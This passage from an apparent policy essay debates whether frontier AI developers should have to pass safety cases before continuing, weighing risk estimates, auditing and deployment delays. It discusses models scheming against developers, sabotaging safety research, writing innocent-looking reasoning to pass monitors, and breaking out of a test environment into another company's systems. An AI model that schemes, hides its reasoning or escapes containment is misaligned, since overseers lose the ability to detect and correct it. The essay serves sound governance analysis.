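The other was scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Even if all the evidence about scheming turned out well, Greenblatt would have put its probability at about 3%, and he thought there was only about a 15% chance that the evidence would turn out that well. To reduce 3% to 0.25%, the company would need a further argument that justified cutting the risk about twelvefold. It could argue that its safeguards would contain a scheming model, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that no affordable safeguards could justify even a tenfold cut.

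If those two estimates are independent, they give a 9% chance (15% × 60%) of reducing the risk from scheming to about 0.3%, which is still slightly too high. The calculation also ignores security. "Less than 20%" therefore looks high by Greenblatt's own figures, although it allows for routes he considered unlikely, such as a breakthrough in understanding models' internal workings.

Companies hope AI will speed up the necessary research. On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimated that AI systems built before the one that outperforms experts would add about six years' worth of work. But five of those years would come from systems so capable that they would need high-assurance safety cases themselves, at least to show they would not sabotage the research.

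All these numbers are one forecaster's personal estimates, and they depend heavily on how likely he initially thought scheming was. He thought that well-regarded colleagues who were two to four times as optimistic still could not confidently rule out scheming.

Greenblatt also thinks writing safety cases harms honest thinking, because it encourages the confirmation bias that Leveson criticised. He worries about tests that would support a safety case if the model passed but would change nobody's plans if it failed. An auditor could check for this by asking the developer to write down, before each test, what it would do if the model failed. Greenblatt would prefer researchers to look for evidence of danger that outsiders can understand.

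### What companies have published since

If nobody builds such a system by January 2029, the forecast will never be tested. Companies' publications so far mostly fit the forecast. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from misalignment as "low" without giving a number, and METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while finding fault with the arguments. But Anthropic was not trying to prove that the risk was below 0.25%, so the absence of such a proof is only weak evidence that it could not produce one.

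The companies have not defined a risk limit that a safety case would have to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it covered below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most of the developers also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so a safety case could follow one of their frameworks perfectly and still overlook a new hazard.

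Greenblatt's prediction that companies would carry on regardless has more direct support. GovAI points out that Anthropic's 2026 policy lets the company signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high while continuing its own work. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This reverses the traditional burden of proof in a safety case.

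OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber risk. It also paused some of its work on models. OpenAI waited because it was in doubt, as advocates of safety cases recommend, but these measures were far smaller than the pause Greenblatt had in mind, which he expected to last many years and end a company's position at the frontier.

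Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. He added that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Staff who threaten to leave may therefore strengthen a safety requirement, but companies preparing to go public also have strong reasons to keep releasing models.

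### Stopping too late

Westover imagines a device that always knows whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. He argues that it would be a mistake to slow down only when the device objects, for several reasons:

- Spies could steal a company's methods and build a dangerous model themselves, even if the company deployed nothing.
- A company that waits until danger is close may find that it cannot stop as quickly as it expected.
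- Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas stopping now would prove that a company is serious and leave more time for an international agreement.
- Companies would have a reason to avoid releasing models or running tests that might reveal dangerous behaviour, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

The first two points are strong objections to a safety case required just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Tests of a finished model could not have prevented the breakout, because it happened much earlier in development.

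Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees throughout development, which would also work for an earlier safety case. OpenAI's September guidelines already ask for a safety case before a training run. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, favours blocking internal use, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. The risk assessments Amodei proposes would include security.

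These versions address much of the timing objection, and a regulator could add a margin for the progress a company might make before it managed to stop. They do less about theft, because a safety case for one model may not cover research methods that would help a thief build another. They also leave Westover's point about credibility unanswered, since a company that promises to halt if its safety case fails is still making a promise about the future.

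The last point on the list is uncertain. Any rule that penalises bad test results gives companies a reason to run fewer tests. A safety case can make missing tests count against a company, but only if the auditors know which tests the company should have run.

### Approval that means little

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to let development continue. He expects "a sort of safetywashing or regulatory capture", in which companies keep taking the same risks with official approval. Without a clear standard, auditors could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

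The first step of this argument could equally lead a strict auditor to refuse every dangerous model, since each is presumed unsafe and nobody can show otherwise. Westover lists this outcome among his lesser worries, because too long a halt could let an adversary build powerful AI first and would delay AI's benefits. Since the state of the science could lead to either strict or lenient decisions, his prediction of lenient approval also depends on his view of incentives.

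Much then depends on what happens while the auditors are undecided. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework on this point. The framework would require CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed evaluator would therefore let models through by being slow. Under Britain's offshore safety case regulations, by contrast, an operator could not run its platform until the regulator accepted its case.

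Joshua Clymer, who led the work that divided safety cases into four kinds of argument, disagrees with part of Westover's first step. He thinks companies can already give high assurance against some catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, because Anthropic's safeguards had withstood thousands of hours of attack by fairly skilled testers. Anthropic has since disclosed that its weapons filters had not been running on many contractor conversations. This makes the example look weaker, because the tests provided no evidence about unfiltered conversations.

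Clymer largely agrees with Westover about AI systems far more capable than people. He does not expect companies to be able to give high assurance against extinction-level threats from such systems for at least five years.

### Slowing down without judging an argument

Westover wants companies to slow down now, under rules that do not depend on a safety case, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research or a limit on the computing power spent on it. Companies would use the time to improve their security and safety work, researchers would develop better ways to assess risk, and governments would seek an international ban until scientists knew how to build powerful AI safely. If no agreement were possible, he would have the United States sabotage Chinese AI development to gain more time.

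The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay several such measures would cause. The first two are steps Anthropic announced in November, and the third is Amodei's proposal for legislation.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
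| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |
| Limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

The first three estimates are Lifland's medians, which have wide uncertainty. The second and third assume that companies keep applying the waiting period as AI advances. The last is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Larsen and Dean advocate the limit, but think even a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over. They would use the year to set up a more lasting policy.

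These rules still need inspectors. Leicht thinks limits on computing power look fairly easy to game. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that enforcing nearly any limit on research inputs, including a delay before internal use, would require auditors to have verified records of how companies use their computing power. Without those records, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. But measuring computing power is probably easier than deciding whether a model is scheming.

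*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, then test that version for a fixed period before using it for other internal work. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. An auditor could easily check the dates, but unless someone also judged the testing, a developer could run weak tests and still comply, which is the problem of checkbox compliance again. A fixed delay gives people time to find a danger but doesn't require anyone to show that there is none.

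### What supporters say the demand achieves

Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from making researchers think more clearly. While working on them, he realised that a fault could be too rare to appear in tests but still appear once millions of people used a model. For example, one copy might come to see people as enemies and persuade the others. He concluded that developers may need varied models that do not share the same faults, an idea he says he would not otherwise have considered.

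Clymer's experience contradicts Greenblatt's prediction about the effect on researchers, but nobody has measured that effect. Clymer's example also supports only writing safety cases, not making progress conditional on them, since a company could get the same benefit from an internal exercise that couldn't stop anything. He thinks that ordinary safety research at an AI company would be more useful than helping it write safety cases, and that reports of observed risks are a better aim for near-term policy.

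The stronger reason for a compulsory safety case is that it turns a gap in knowledge into the developer's problem. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make confidently to continue safely:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
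3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect any reasoning about subversion.

A developer that cannot support one of these claims knows what research it has to do next. METR found such a gap by asking questions about Anthropic's pilot report: training might have taught the model to write innocent-looking reasoning, which was a problem for the fourth claim. But METR found this gap without any power to halt development.

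Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying such claims. In Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she complains that companies' statements about the risk of losing control are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence so that scientists can form their own views and judge whether the investigators are competent, and she thinks shared standards could follow.

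A supporter of safety cases could answer that a vague claim should fail, as it would under the traditional burden of proof. But auditors who failed every company for vagueness would have to explain what would have been precise enough, and Cotra argues that nobody has agreed on that. Buhl and colleagues hope outsiders will spot shortcomings in a written argument, but outsiders can do so only if they also see the evidence. Cotra's proposal would make later safety cases easier to challenge, so it conflicts with requiring safety cases mainly over which should come first.

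Supporters also argue that a safety gate matches the length of a delay to the risk, whereas a 90-day waiting period delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. Lifland and colleagues expect companies under a risk limit to have a reason to choose safer methods, even ones that are ten times less efficient, and to move faster when they have a strong safety case. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner made a similar point after OpenAI's pause, arguing that companies need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay (Axios).

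This advantage depends on how well anyone can measure the risk. If two competent auditors could estimate the same model's monthly risk at 0.1% and 5%, the delay would depend mostly on which auditor the company got. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

A third reply is that auditors need some basis for refusing a model, even an imperfect one. Lifland thinks disputed judgements about whether to block a model are unavoidable for now, but he still wants the government to be able to block models because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. Mowshowitz also doubts that companies' incentives are good enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that legal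 liability is vital but cannot ensure safety by itself.

Irving (2026) observes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. He was discussing promises to pause if rivals did, but evidence about whether a model is safe is often ambiguous too. This supports letting someone outside the company decide, though an outsider could hesitate for the same reason.

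The AI Futures Project has published both sides of this dispute. In August, Lifland and colleagues called a risk limit enforced by outside assessors their best guess at the ideal system, but warned that it needed preparation and depended on a competent and well-meaning government. In November, Westover objected to relying on safety cases "right now". The two positions are compatible if a government starts with simple limits and introduces safety cases once auditors have better methods. But auditors may never develop those methods if companies don't have to submit anything for them to judge.

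### Facts, incentives and acceptable risk

Some of these disagreements are about facts that research could settle. Developers could train models to scheme and see how often auditors catch them, although a model that schemes without such training might behave differently. Researchers could also test whether teams that write safety cases find more planted faults than teams that collect evidence of danger. It is harder to test how long society needs to make AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, whereas Lifland thinks this would require many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

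The dispute over whether approval would become a formality is about incentives. A better test for scheming would not resolve it, because an auditor under pressure can ignore a good test. The outcome depends on who pays the auditors, what happens if they miss a deadline, and whether a company can replace them with more lenient ones. Evidence from other industries is mixed. British offshore regulators got platforms changed, but the independent adviser for the Nimrod aircraft approved work without reading it.

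The remaining disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable, which explains some of the apparent conflict between forecasts. Clymer thinks developers could become more than 90% confident that a superhuman system is safe, or perhaps more than 95% with a couple of years of careful research. They would start with an AI system they trusted, use it to confirm that a slightly more capable one is safe, and repeat this up to the superhuman system. Each step adds some doubt. If each of ten steps were independently 99% reliable, developers would end up about 90% confident (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90).

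Clymer does not consider that level of assurance good enough in the near term. A 5% to 10% chance of disaster is 20 to 40 times Greenblatt's limit of 0.25%. Clymer's view of what developers can achieve and Greenblatt's forecast could therefore both be right.

The example limit from Lifland and colleagues, a 1% risk every month, adds up to about 11% in a year (1 − 0.99^12). In about a week, a company running at that level would take on all the risk Greenblatt allows for its entire lifetime.

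Greenblatt chose a limit of 0.25% partly by comparing the danger of going ahead with the harm of waiting. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, and advanced AI might prevent some of those deaths. He also has some sympathy for a limit of 1%. Someone who gives more weight to future generations would want a lower limit, and someone who expects a hostile government to build the technology first might accept a higher one. An auditor cannot derive the right limit from test results, so a government that required safety cases would have to choose it or leave the choice to the auditor.
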